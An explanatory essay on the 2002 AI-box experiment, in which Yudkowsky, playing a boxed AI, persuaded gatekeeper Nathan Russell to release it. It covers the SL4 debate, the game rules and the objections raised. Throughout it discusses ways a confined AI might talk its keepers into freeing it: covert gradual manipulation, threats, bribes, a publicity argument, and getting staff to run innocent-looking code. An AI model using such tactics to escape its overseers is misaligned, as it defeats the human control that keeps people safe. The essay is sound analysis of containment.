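# The First AI-Box Experiment: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell on the SL4 Mailing List, March 2002

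## What was the argument about keeping an AI in a box?

In March 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 22-year-old AI theorist, played an artificial intelligence locked inside a computer. Over a private text chat, he persuaded Nathan Russell, who played its keeper, to let it out. The two men had arranged the game on a mailing list called SL4, and they told the list only how it ended. People still discuss it because it was an early attempt to test whether a person can safely talk to a mind much cleverer than any human's, and because the secrecy makes it hard to settle what the result proves.

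An *AI box* is a sealed computer whose AI can affect the world only through a text channel to its keepers. On the list, a *transhuman AI* is one that thinks faster and better than any human. In the game, the *AI party* plays the boxed AI, and the *gatekeeper* decides whether to let it out. The *handicap* is what the AI party pays if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box, $10 in the first game. Russell did not play under the best-known rules for such games, which Yudkowsky (2002) announced in July 2002 in *AI-Box Experiments* as a suggested protocol based on the two games he had played by then.

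### The mailing list

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky had devised a scale that ranked people by how much future technology they could contemplate calmly, and level four included superintelligent AI and other radical prospects. In October 2000 he explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a person's level marks what no longer shocks them, although many readers took it to measure what fascinated them. Somebody at level two, for example, can think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". A list named for level four was therefore for people who were no longer amazed by superintelligence and wanted to argue about the details.

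SL4 split off from an older mailing list, the Extropians, which the Extropy Institute had launched in the 1990s. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes them as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians" (transhumanists want to use technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits). Prominent members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Yudkowsky liked the list but was impatient with it. When he started an earlier spin-off in April 1999, he passed on three complaints about the Extropians list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999): too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts.

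SL4's first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. Some later accounts, including the history page on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, date the list's creation to "around 2001". That is too late, because the archive holds a message from April 2000. In it, Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, the head of a small technology company, answered the warning by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems that new technologies might cause something like human extinction.

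SL4's readership overlapped heavily with the Extropians'. A month before the game, SL4 held its first live chat on a server the Extropy Institute lent it. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which announced the chat, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. It was moderated and favored advanced topics over the basics. So most of the people who argued there about boxing an AI had already come across the idea.

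Yudkowsky had a professional stake in the question as well. In July 2000 he had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and in 2002 he signed his messages as its Research Fellow. The "Singularity" in the name is the moment when minds greater than human ones begin to drive technical progress, after which, on this view, human forecasts are of little use. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used *Friendly*, with a capital, to describe an AI whose design makes it benevolent towards people.

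### The proposal and the standard reply

The idea of confining a dangerous AI was at least a decade old by 2002. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited it to Drexler. Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but he thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced, and use the results safely. In the version discussed on the mailing lists, the programmers build the AI on sealed hardware, with a single communication line to them, and keep it there until they are convinced it is safe.

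If an AI is kept in a box, its builders can inspect it before releasing it, so nobody has to solve the hard problem of designing a trustworthy mind in advance. James Rogers made a similar argument on the Extropians list in October 2000. He argued that an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, so its makers could put hard limits on its computing resources until they had better safeguards. He thought even a constrained AI would be enormously useful, and hoped it would earn enough money to start moving people off the planet. He wanted to be watching from a very safe distance when anybody released an unconstrained one.

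The reply to all such schemes runs in three steps.

1. A box needs a channel. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, answered Rogers that an AI with no means of communicating is "a giant space heater", and its owners might as well switch it off.
2. The channel ends at a person. Engineers can harden the hardware as much as they like, and somebody must still read what comes out and hold the power to open the box.
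3. Words can change what a person wants. The AI has no need to break the lock if it can bring the keeper round to unlocking it.

Hardly anyone disputed the first two steps, though Vinge's essay adds to the first. Vinge argued that rules built into an AI's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would also make it less able than rivals without them, and that human competition would then favour those rivals. The same pressure applies to limits on a channel. A keeper who lets through only a yes or a no each week runs less risk than one who holds long conversations, but gets much less use out of the AI.

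The argument depends on the third step, and its supporters had different ideas about how the persuasion would work. Vinge relied on speed. He imagined a person shut in a house with limited data access to masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge considered speed alone the weak form of superhumanity, and a mind better in kind would presumably do better still. However, a prisoner with little data may run short of things to learn about the masters long before running short of time, which the thought experiment leaves out.

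Fabulich described a political way out of the box that didn't require the AI to be a genius. Once the public could hear the AI's case against its imprisonment, a liberal democracy would struggle to hold it forever while it begged for slightly more access, monitored access, or just a web browser, since each concession would look harmless by itself.

Yudkowsky raised another problem with the proposal in July 2002, a few months after the game. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he reported that the people he was arguing with kept saying they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them it was Friendly. That plan commits the keepers in advance to opening the box for a good enough argument. They cannot refuse to listen, since listening is how they mean to find out whether the AI is safe, and an unsafe but persuasive AI passes the test as well as a safe one does. A keeper who vows never to open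 the box avoids this problem but gives up the original plan, in which the AI eventually comes out.

Some people wanted more safeguards. Finlayson (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, allowed that an AI might argue its way out of its box, perhaps even rightly in its own view. He proposed keeping it away from sensitive systems with the kind of access controls that already apply to people. Its keepers would monitor it more closely as it grew in power, and could stop the program if it turned out to be bad for humanity. This is sensible up to a point, and requiring more than one person to release the AI does weaken the argument that it could talk its way out. But people would still have to administer the access controls and decide whether to stop the program. Yudkowsky (2002), in another message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, argued along these lines about larger "boxes" such as a sealed laboratory,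 which he called moot if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. However, one keeper's surrender would not show that a whole laboratory must give way.

### Yudkowsky's message of December 1999

Yudkowsky had imagined himself as the AI's keeper more than two years before the game. Ken Clements had remarked on the Extropians list that his group had found a way around every method it proposed for preventing a runaway AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on 13 December, in *Re: purpose of AIs*, that the problem looks worse the smarter you are.

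He imagined a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times his own intelligence, running on an isolated Linux machine and able only to print text to a terminal. He thought this set-up unrealistically favourable to the keeper, since the first such AI would more likely run on a supercomputer or across a network of machines. He would begin absolutely determined to keep it in, and he wrote that this "might be a fair fight". But if he let the AI talk to him instead of taking a sledgehammer to the box, he wrote, "I'm going to lose eventually".

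He thought he knew enough cognitive science and philosophy to resist an open attempt to argue him out of his purpose, to ignore anything that looked like such an attempt, and to notice if something odd was happening to his own mind in time to smash the machine. He thought someone without those defences who was willing to talk philosophy with the AI would be no obstacle. To defeat him, the AI would have to work covertly, through changes each too small to notice, which together would remove his determination to destroy it before he could see that he was losing it. He thought a mild transhuman might or might not manage this, but he gave himself no chance against a "Power", meaning a mind far beyond that level.

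Yudkowsky's account of how a resolute person might fail is clever, but he had no observed example of anyone being worn down in this way, and was predicting his own behaviour from reasoning alone.

Readers who know only Yudkowsky's later work may be surprised that he wrote that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend. He saw fairly deep reasons to think that anyone self-aware enough to put up a fight would do the same. He called letting the AI out "the correct thing to do", and argued that anyone who refrained from smashing the box was probably in a mood to reason and so would come to agree.

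The AI could therefore get out of the box in two quite different ways. It could manipulate the keeper, altering the keeper's will without the keeper noticing, or it could persuade the keeper with an honest argument whose conclusion was true, in which case letting it out would not be a mistake. In 1999 Yudkowsky believed in both possibilities, and he was confident that the keeper would open the box partly because he thought the keeper should.

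### How his view had changed by 2002

Yudkowsky believed the box ought to open because of what he then thought AI was for. The day before, in an earlier message in the same thread, *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) had written that the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than human, thereby "ending human history before it gets ugly". By "ugly" he meant nanotechnological war and the like. He thought nobody could know what would come afterwards, but that it was probably better than leaving things to human minds until they blew themselves up. The spin-off list he had started that April existed to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and on these views a locked box would mostly cause delay.

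By the time of the game he had given up at least part of this. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places his change of mind between 2000 and 2003, including the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In June 2001 the institute published version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, his book on how to design a benevolent AI. He would have had little reason to write it if he still expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right thing to do. The book came with praise from Drexler, whom Vinge had credited with the idea of confinement.

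It is harder to tell how far the change had gone by March 2002. That June, Eugen Leitl told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that any self-improving AI that took off was "defaulted for Blight", meaning it would turn out malign unless something prevented it. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Yudkowsky (2002) objected to the word "defaulted". So he had stopped treating release as plainly correct, but he did not accept that disaster was the default. His language about the box had certainly changed by July, when he described escape as a security breach, writing that an AI could "hack into the surrounding humans mentally" whatever the digital and physical precautions. He still expected the keeper to lose, as he had in 1999, but he now treated the loss as a danger.

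### The two claims in dispute

Yudkowsky's July 2002 announcement opens with an imaginary conversation that he expected his readers to recognise. Person1 proposes keeping the AI in a sealed box. Person2 replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman one would talk its way out, since it could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Person1 cannot see how, and then insists there is no chance of it, because "I can always just say no". Yudkowsky wrote both parts, and Person1 is a convenient opponent. Rogers, for one, had based his argument on limits to the machine's resources and made no claims about his own willpower.

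The conversation mixes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a transhuman AI could find words that would make its keeper open the box. The second is that a keeper who has firmly resolved to refuse cannot be moved by any words.

The claim about the AI concerned a kind of mind that nobody in 2002 could examine. It rested on the general idea that greater intelligence brings greater power over other minds. *About the AI box experiment*, a later critique, points out an exception: humans cannot take over a cat's mind, especially through a terminal suited only to communicating with cats. Unlike a cat, a human keeper can follow an argument, weigh a promise and understand a threat, so the comparison weakens the claim less than it seems to. But it does show that a gap in intelligence is not enough by itself, and that the claim needs some account of what would make the keeper susceptible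 to the AI's influence.

Person1 is right that nothing can physically stop a keeper from typing "no", and Person2 never denies it. But Person2 says the AI "would make you want to let it out", and the ability to refuse does not protect a keeper who wants to open the box. Person1 also says he cannot imagine anything that would change his mind. This is weak evidence, since someone who has never heard the winning argument, if there is one, would say the same. Yudkowsky also relied on introspection in his 1999 message, but he predicted his own defeat.

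A game between two people gives stronger evidence if the gatekeeper opens the box than if the gatekeeper refuses. If a human can talk a resolute gatekeeper into opening it, then the claim that words cannot persuade such a person is false for at least that gatekeeper. The claim about transhuman AI also gains some support, because a cleverer mind could presumably do whatever the human did. If the human fails, a transhuman might still succeed. SL4 subscribers had no transhuman AI to test, but some were sure that they could refuse to let one out.

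## What did Yudkowsky and Russell agree to, and what did they report?

According to Yudkowsky, the game began with a conversation he had already had many times. Somebody proposed keeping an AI isolated in its computer, and he gave the standard reply. The other person could hardly imagine that "ANY possible combination of words" might overturn a belief they had firmly settled on in advance. This time, instead of arguing further, Yudkowsky offered to test the question by playing the AI himself.

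Yudkowsky wrote that account in 2008, six years after the event, and doesn't name the other speaker. He must mean Russell, because he goes on to describe playing the game against the same person and winning. But he introduces the remark with "as they usually do", so it may blend things that several people had said to him, and nobody should take it for Russell's exact words. The speaker also only finds defeat hard to imagine, which is milder than the version in the imaginary dialogue of July 2002, where Person1 declares that there is "no chance" of persuasion.

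The public part of the game took place in an SL4 thread titled *The "AI Box" experiment*. Yudkowsky's July announcement lists four messages from it, numbered 79, 83, 87 and 92 in the list's archive for March 2002. If the archive numbered messages as they arrived, only ten others came in between, so the episode passed quickly. The one firm date is 8 March, when Russell replied in the thread that he had let the AI out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* cites that message as evidence that Yudkowsky won. In his own accounts, Yudkowsky gives the result and links to the thread or recalls the game, but he doesn't quote Russell's statement.

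Others on the list seem to have accepted the result. David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in the second game that July, told Yudkowsky beforehand that he remembered the previous gatekeeper letting him out, though McFadzean did not regard this as proof of anything.

### The terms in March

According to Yudkowsky's page on the experiment, both 2002 games took place "without prior agreed-upon rules except for secrecy and a 2-hour minimum time". The other known terms come from the offer itself. They would meet in a private chat channel, and if Russell had not let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would send him $10 by PayPal. Russell could resolve to believe whatever he liked, as strongly and as far in advance as he liked. Neither would reveal anything except the outcome, a condition Yudkowsky set so that later defenders of boxing an AI could not say they would have played differently.

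The gatekeeper's freedom to resolve responds directly to the original remark. If firm resolve protects a person against any words, the gatekeeper should have every chance to form it. However, Yudkowsky does not say what Russell resolved, or whether he prepared at all.

Russell would gain $10 if he refused to let the AI out and pay nothing if he gave in, so his only material incentive was to keep the box shut. The incentive was weak, and a gatekeeper who found the conversation interesting could easily have forgotten it. Still, under the terms they had announced, Yudkowsky was not paying Russell to lose.

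The two-hour minimum mattered more, because without it Russell could have typed "no", logged off and collected his $10, and the game would have tested nothing. The talk could go on longer if both wanted it to. The terms did not specify what Russell had to do during those two hours, or whether he had to read what Yudkowsky typed. They also did not specify whether Yudkowsky could offer him real money, what would count as letting the AI out, or who would settle a disagreement.

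### The July 2002 protocol

Yudkowsky filled these gaps only after the second game, in the protocol he announced on 6 July 2002. His page has changed a little since then, so its wording may differ in places from the original. It now credits his institute under its later name and includes a recommendation from a reader, the cryptographer Hal Finney, that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before a game.

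Under the rules, the AI can promise the gatekeeper "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the human playing it cannot offer $100 after the game, get someone else to offer it, or hire thugs to threaten the gatekeeper. The only real money allowed is the handicap. The rule bans "any real-world considerations". Taken literally, this might also exclude arguing that a win for the AI would be good publicity for AI safety. All of the examples involve bribes and threats, though, and Yudkowsky does not say how far the rule extends.

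The gatekeeper must also release the AI voluntarily. The AI does not win if the gatekeeper types "You are out" in answer to an unrelated question, or makes a mistake that would free a real AI, such as accepting a complicated blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or allowing an internet connection believed to be "input-only". Even a request for a web page sends some text out, and a clever machine could exploit that. In this respect the game is harder for the AI party than escape would be for a real AI, which could use any security flaw it found without anyone's consent.

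However, a gatekeeper who opens the box because of an invented danger has still opened it voluntarily. The AI party may lie, and is free of the ethical limits that people normally observe when persuading each other. Even a telephone call outside the game, in which the player swears that the AI is being honest, may be another tactic. If a real emergency came up and the players needed to trust each other, the AI party could always concede.

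Most of the rules for the gatekeeper prevent the gatekeeper from winning by refusing to play. The gatekeeper has to talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time, and may not spend it turned away, listening to classical music. Until that time has passed, the gatekeeper also may not arrange to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom, and the AI can't lose unless the AI party concedes.

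Other rules deal with demands that no human player could meet. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer before opening the box, the AI party can say that the AI has provided one, and both players then assume that it has. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party can say that a week has passed. The AI party also reports the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, so the gatekeeper cannot declare that the cure killed all the patients or that the AI's source code is malicious. By default, the AI party also decides how the imaginary AI came to exist.

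This gives the AI party a lot of control over the story but none over the gatekeeper's response. The gatekeeper can accept that the cure works and still say no. The protocol lets the gatekeeper resist by logic, by illogic, by simply refusing to be convinced, or even by dropping out of character, provided the gatekeeper keeps talking. So a gatekeeper may point out halfway through that the AI is really a man at a keyboard who will owe $10 in an hour. The gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute about the protocol, although the AI party may argue for its own reading.

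Unless the players agree otherwise, the gatekeeper plays a character who knows the AI project intimately and understands at least as much about the Singularity as the gatekeeper does. This character has the right to release the AI and is the only person with the power to do so. Yudkowsky accepted that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but he did not want to test that question.

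There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult real friends during the game or make the AI face an imaginary committee. The protocol therefore does not test schemes that require several people to agree before the AI gets out. Yudkowsky suggested that others might try variants with a committee of gatekeepers. He also suggested a version in which the AI could win by passing the gatekeeper a Trojan horse, with a third party reading the chat to judge whether it had succeeded. He said he did not have time for such complicated games.

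Under "Suggestions" in the protocol, Yudkowsky advises the players to announce the game and the size of the handicap in a public forum beforehand. If the AI gets out, the gatekeeper should report it, with a digital signature if the gatekeeper has one. If the AI stays in, the AI party should report that. Having the loser announce the result is sensible when nobody else can see the chat, since a player has little reason to invent a defeat. Russell's message of 8 March followed this pattern four months before Yudkowsky wrote it down.

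The table sets the terms of Russell's game beside the later protocol.

| Matter | Russell's game, March 2002 | July 2002 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least two hours | A minimum that the players set beforehand; Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours |
| Money | $10 to Russell if the AI stayed in | A handicap of whatever size the players choose |
| Real-world bribes and threats | No agreed rule | Forbidden |
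| What counts as release | No agreed rule | A real, voluntary decision by the gatekeeper |
| Gatekeeper's attention | A two-hour conversation, with no further rule | The gatekeeper must keep talking and stay engaged |
| Dropping out of character | No agreed rule | The gatekeeper may do so |
| Disputes | No agreed rule | The gatekeeper decides |
| Secrecy | Everything except the outcome | The same, unless both players consent to disclosure |
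| Announcing a release | Russell posted a message on SL4 | The gatekeeper sends a public message |

Yudkowsky says he kept to the AI's side of the protocol voluntarily in both earlier games. In 2008 he added that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. These assurances rest on his word, and Russell could hardly have contradicted him without disclosing something about the chat, which he had agreed not to do. Yudkowsky also wrote the rules after he had played, so it is not surprising that they fit his conduct. But he was specific about what he ruled out, and if he had secretly paid Russell, the assurance would have been a plain lie.

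Yudkowsky gave no such assurance about the gatekeepers. He wrote that he wished he had thought to specify their side of the protocol in the earlier games. This may mean that Russell or McFadzean tried something the protocol now forbids, such as demanding something Yudkowsky could not simulate, but he doesn't say so. He may only have realized afterwards what a gatekeeper could have done.

The missing rules could have made Russell either more or less likely to open the box. Without a ban on stalling or impossible demands, he had more ways to avoid losing than a gatekeeper under the July protocol, which makes his decision to open the box more impressive. But no one had told him, as the July protocol told gatekeepers, that he could step out of the part or reject a good argument for no reason. He may have felt that playing fairly meant answering the AI as a conscientious researcher would, and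 giving way if he ran out of answers.

### The conversation itself

Almost nothing is public about what the two men typed to each other. In the July protocol, Yudkowsky advises players to type in their current times when they arrange to meet, so they can check the time difference. He says he "learned the hard way" to do this. He also warns that typing may be slower than players expect. He doesn't say which of his two early games taught him either lesson.

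Yudkowsky wrote on the protocol page, "No, I will not tell you how I did it". When a subscriber to the Extropians list asked that July to see the conversations, he refused, and joked that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives its holder complete control of a computer, and the joke encouraged the idea that he had found a phrase or an argument that would work on anybody.

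Yudkowsky later hinted otherwise. Readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, noticed that he was using the site and voted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky" onto its front page. He felt obliged to tell them something, and replied that there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". When he repeated this in 2008, he said it was the only information about his method that anyone had yet convinced him to give up. He had played five games by then, and he did not single out the one with Russell.

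In the same account he mentioned two guesses that people had put to him. One was that the AI had threatened to destroy the world when it eventually got out, unless the gatekeeper released it at once. The other was that it had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. He did not deny trying either, but he thought a gatekeeper would probably keep saying no to both. He also thought people suggested such answers because they wanted the problem to look easy.

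If the hint is true, Yudkowsky had no single trick that would work on everyone. He could still have succeeded in many other ways, such as by choosing arguments to suit Russell, appealing to his sympathy, or simply persisting for two hours or more. "The hard way" could mean either covert manipulation or honest persuasion, the two routes Yudkowsky had imagined in 1999.

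## What could one secret result prove?

Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 that David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in the second game, had told him Russell's defeat "doesn't constitute a proof". By Yudkowsky's account, McFadzean was still convinced that nothing Yudkowsky could say would make him let the AI out.

McFadzean's reasoning was sound. Russell's release of the AI can refute the claim that words never persuade a resolute person, but McFadzean's claim was about himself, and Russell might have been easier to persuade. Still, the result should have made McFadzean less sure, because Russell had presumably expected to hold out too. A gatekeeper's confidence was therefore a less reliable predictor of the outcome than it had seemed.

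### The objections of July 2002

Members of the Extropians list argued about the games over four days that July. Yudkowsky opened the thread by announcing his new protocol and both games he had played, so the people who replied were judging two releases at once and seldom distinguished Russell's game from McFadzean's.

Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous. He wrote that the person playing the AI might lie, and that the first lie might be agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the AI party could not cheat alone, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends a message saying "I let the AI out". He added that if the AI party could get the gatekeeper to agree to break the rules, "that shows something in itself".

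Russell had no protocol to appeal to in March, but he announced the release himself, so Yudkowsky could not have won just by declaring victory. That guards against a false claim by Yudkowsky alone, but not against collusion. If Yudkowsky had paid Russell to report a release, the report would show only that Russell would lie for money.

Wiik also asked what such a game would prove. Yudkowsky answered, fairly narrowly, that it would show people who couldn't imagine giving in "that they are wrong". This claim is about how well people judge their own resistance, so testing it requires gatekeepers who really are determined to refuse, but not a transhuman AI.

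Hal Finney told Yudkowsky that he would never have believed two hours of talk could change the mind of somebody who seemed firmly committed, and he accepted that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive. But he wondered whether the gatekeepers were really committed, since they had only said they were. What did they imagine would happen if they changed their minds, and why did they want to keep the AI in the box at all? A gatekeeper who has vividly pictured the AI killing everyone has a reason to reject even an argument he can't answer, while one who thinks of the box as a rule of the game may give in as soon as the AI says something clever.

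Finney proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game, suggest reasons for keeping the AI in, and publish the transcript of that conversation. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time.

The proposal would keep the game secret but use an interview to record the gatekeeper's resolve before anyone knew the result. Without such a record, a defender of boxes can dismiss any release by saying that the gatekeeper can't have been resolute, since he gave in. If giving in counts as proof of weak resolve, no game could show a resolute gatekeeper giving in. But the interview might misrepresent or change the gatekeeper's resolve, since some people exaggerate their commitment in front of an audience and others harden once they have defended a position in public. Finney thought of it four months too late for Russell's game.

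Colin Hales doubted that the situation could arise. He asked how a mind sealed in a machine could come to understand people, and compared it to learning the piano by correspondence without ears, fingers or a keyboard. He told Yudkowsky that an AI which understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out "would never be in the bottle in the first ...".

Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to propose training the AI in the outside world and boxing it afterwards. Hales had already considered a similar idea and thought such an AI would be a copy of one that was already free. He told Yudkowsky that the scenario was "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He also thought a box would do harm, because an AI that began life in isolation would learn from isolation and deprivation. He wanted AIs to live in the open from the first day and learn niceness by experiencing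 it, though he admitted that "we all die" if this failed.

Hales had found a real difference between the game and a sealed AI. Yudkowsky had spent his life among people and shared a language and a mailing list with Russell, so he started with an understanding of Russell that a sealed AI might lack. Hales was probably too pessimistic about learning from a distance, because language models have since learned a great deal about human beliefs and feelings from text. His objection also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's answer to Wiik, because a person can misjudge his own resistance whether a human or an AI is trying to persuade him.

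Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who played role-playing games, suggested another remedy for weak motivation. He told Yudkowsky that players could stage the experiment as a role-playing scenario, with a setting that gave the humans good reason to keep the AI in. A committee of gatekeepers could sit in one room while the AI talked to them through a computer link. Sandberg wrote that he might try it with his own group, but that it might be too easy because they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

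Yudkowsky wanted to hear the results but asked Sandberg to label them as role-playing. He argued that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance of winning, whereas if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance in his experiment, "that would have been a fair answer to the question". Sandberg replied that experienced role-players don't need winners and play to find out what happens when people with different aims collide. He still wanted strict limits. For example, the AI could hand over computer code, but the humans could examine it for years before running it.

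Nobody knows which of these activities Russell thought he was doing. Someone testing his own resolve tries to keep the AI in, but a role-player may let it out because that makes a better story.

### The case for secrecy and its costs

Yudkowsky wrote that he kept both conversations secret because, if he published them, people would read the transcript and say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would have a harder time convincing themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

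This reasoning has some merit. If Yudkowsky chose his arguments to suit Russell, they would probably look weak to everybody else. A reader who knows the ending and can take breaks is also badly placed to judge how an argument felt two hours into a conversation. Such readers might wrongly conclude that they couldn't be persuaded, when they had only resisted arguments meant for someone else. Privacy also helps the game, because a gatekeeper who expected strangers to read the log would have an extra reason to refuse, the fear of looking foolish, and both players would avoid anything personal.

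Posters on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum, later raised a more practical argument. In *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) asked how good Yudkowsky's argument could be if he wouldn't expose it to scrutiny. Another poster, DanielLC, replied that people who saw one method would guard against it and think themselves safe. Arepo thought Yudkowsky could easily have met this worry by revealing a few methods and then winning with a new one. Without that, Arepo thought, the games had an "air of stage magic" that made them less convincing as evidence.

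DanielLC's best argument was that if only one sequence of words could open the box, Yudkowsky would have been very lucky to find it on his first attempt, so there are probably many. This is reasonable, but Yudkowsky had been thinking about the problem since at least 1999, so he was hardly guessing at random. The argument also assumes that words opened the box, which is what the sceptics wanted to check.

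Secrecy also kept useful information from anyone who wanted to build a better box. In *The AI Box Experiment*, an undated thread on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a poster called Byzantine Laser wanted a list of the winning tactics as a starting point for preventing them. Another poster, Arenamontanus, thought the list would be of limited help against a superintelligence, because it would contain only tactics that humans can think of. He compared designing defences from it to chimpanzees building a trap for humans and checking that no chimpanzee could get out. He may be right, but a box is still inadequate if an ordinary human can talk his way out of it, and its builders would want to know why it failed.

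The biggest problem with the secrecy is that nobody can check why Russell gave in. Yudkowsky may have spent hours building an argument that would have worked on half the list, or Russell may have got bored, and SL4 subscribers would have read the same message either way. By withholding the log, Yudkowsky also kept readers from objecting, "I wouldn't have been convinced by that." Some of them would have been complacent, but others might have been right.

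*AI-box experiment* calls the secrecy contrary to the methods of science. Arenamontanus, though impressed by the games, thought it "obviously should go", with cuts to the transcript if the AI used sensitive blackmail. A less drastic option was to have someone both players trusted read the log and tell the list only, for example, whether Yudkowsky had offered real money or whether Russell had seemed to be trying. Secrecy makes sense as a tactic against overconfident people looking for an excuse, but it is much less useful to a reader who has no fixed opinion and wants to know what happened.

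### What follows from one release

Suppose the game was honest and Russell opened the box because of what Yudkowsky typed. That would disprove the claim that nobody can change a resolute person's mind only if Russell had firmly resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky's terms allowed such a resolution but didn't require it, and a person can find it hard to imagine losing without having resolved to refuse.

*AI-box experiment* raises another objection to the further inference that a more capable AI could do whatever Yudkowsky did. It argues that persuasion can get harder as the gap in intellect widens, and invites readers to try convincing a two-year-old that they don't want a cookie. But a toddler is as poor a comparison as a cat, since Russell could evidently follow whatever Yudkowsky wrote. A cleverer machine would only have to type something as good. To do that, it would have to understand people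 about as well as Yudkowsky did, and Hales's doubt still applies there.

A release is stronger evidence than a refusal. As an invented example, gatekeepers might open the box in 5% of games for irrelevant reasons, such as boredom, but in 30% if skilled talk can move resolute people. A release would then be six times as likely if talk has this power, and should raise a person's confidence that it does from 50% to about 86%. A refusal would lower that confidence only to about 42%.

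The value of Russell's message depends heavily on how often people open the box for reasons a real AI couldn't use, and in March 2002 nobody knew how often that happened. If gatekeepers give in for such reasons in 25% of games and persuasion raises the total to 50%, a release is only twice as likely when persuasion works as when it doesn't, and the same person's confidence should rise only to 67%.

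One game is also weak evidence of how often the AI party can expect to win. For one success in one attempt, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate. The lower end is 2.5% because a player who wins only one game in forty still has a 2.5% chance of winning the single game he plays. Counting McFadzean's release raises the lower end to about 16%. Both intervals are valid only if Yudkowsky drew his gatekeepers at random from the people who might one day guard an AI, but Russell was a subscriber to Yudkowsky's mailing list who had taken up his offer.

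A low success rate would not be much comfort. *AI-box experiment* points out that a real AI would have far longer than two hours and would need to succeed only once. With an independent 2.5% chance of persuading each keeper, it would have about a 64% chance of persuading at least one of forty keepers.

No sensible laboratory would give each of forty people the power to release an AI. Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's comparison with real prisoners: many presumably argue for their freedom, but very few get out that way. A prison has rules, checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards, and a prisoner has to get past all of them. Decivre, in the same thread, added that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys. In Russell's game, the same man talked to the AI and had the power to release it. Arenamontanus agreed with Decivre up to a point, but noted that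 an AI might not need the keys if it could get someone to follow innocent-looking advice or run a program for it.

### Other explanations of Russell's decision

The most cynical explanation is that the games never happened. A poster on the *Eclipse Phase* forum called gambler1650, who wrote as a scientist, suggested that one person had used two accounts or that two people had agreed to pretend. Arenamontanus claimed to know some of those involved and called them "very sincere", but conceded that gambler1650 would have to judge Arenamontanus's credibility too. Nobody has produced evidence of collusion, and Russell would have had to lie to a list he belonged to, for no known reward. Collusion is therefore unlikely, but secrecy prevents the two players from disproving it.

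The publicity explanation is more interesting, because Russell could have acted on it without telling a lie. Arepo heard it from a friend. On this theory, Yudkowsky stopped speaking as the AI and argued as himself:

1. The gatekeeper doesn't want anybody to create such an AI.
2. The gatekeeper should therefore do things that make its creation less likely.
3. News that an AI had talked its way out of the box would make its creation less likely.
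4. So the gatekeeper should let the AI out.

DanielLC thought this made no sense, because Yudkowsky would not need the experiment if he could convince the gatekeeper that boxes were unsafe. He also thought that it would require both players to lie and that Yudkowsky was extremely averse to lying. Arepo answered that the real audience was everyone who would later hear about the mysterious result. Arepo saw nothing in Yudkowsky's public statements that contradicted the theory, though he agreed that it went against the spirit of the game.

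The first premise fits 2002 badly, since Yudkowsky's institute existed to build an AI and many SL4 subscribers hoped it would. But the argument would work just as well if the gatekeeper merely wanted other builders to stop trusting boxes. *AI-box experiment* lists a similar argument among the AI's options, and notes that it works even on a gatekeeper who has dropped out of character. The March rules didn't forbid it. If it persuaded Russell, the game has no bearing on real boxes, because releasing a dangerous AI would not be a harmless warning. Yudkowsky later said he had not violated the spirit of the experiment, which counts against his having used this argument, although he never mentioned it by name.

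Russell may also have sympathized with the AI, as Yudkowsky had in 1999. If so, the imaginary AI only had to appeal to hopes Russell already held. He would then be a poor stand-in for a hostile or indifferent gatekeeper, but perhaps a good one for the staff of an AI laboratory, who are likely to have hopes for what they are building.

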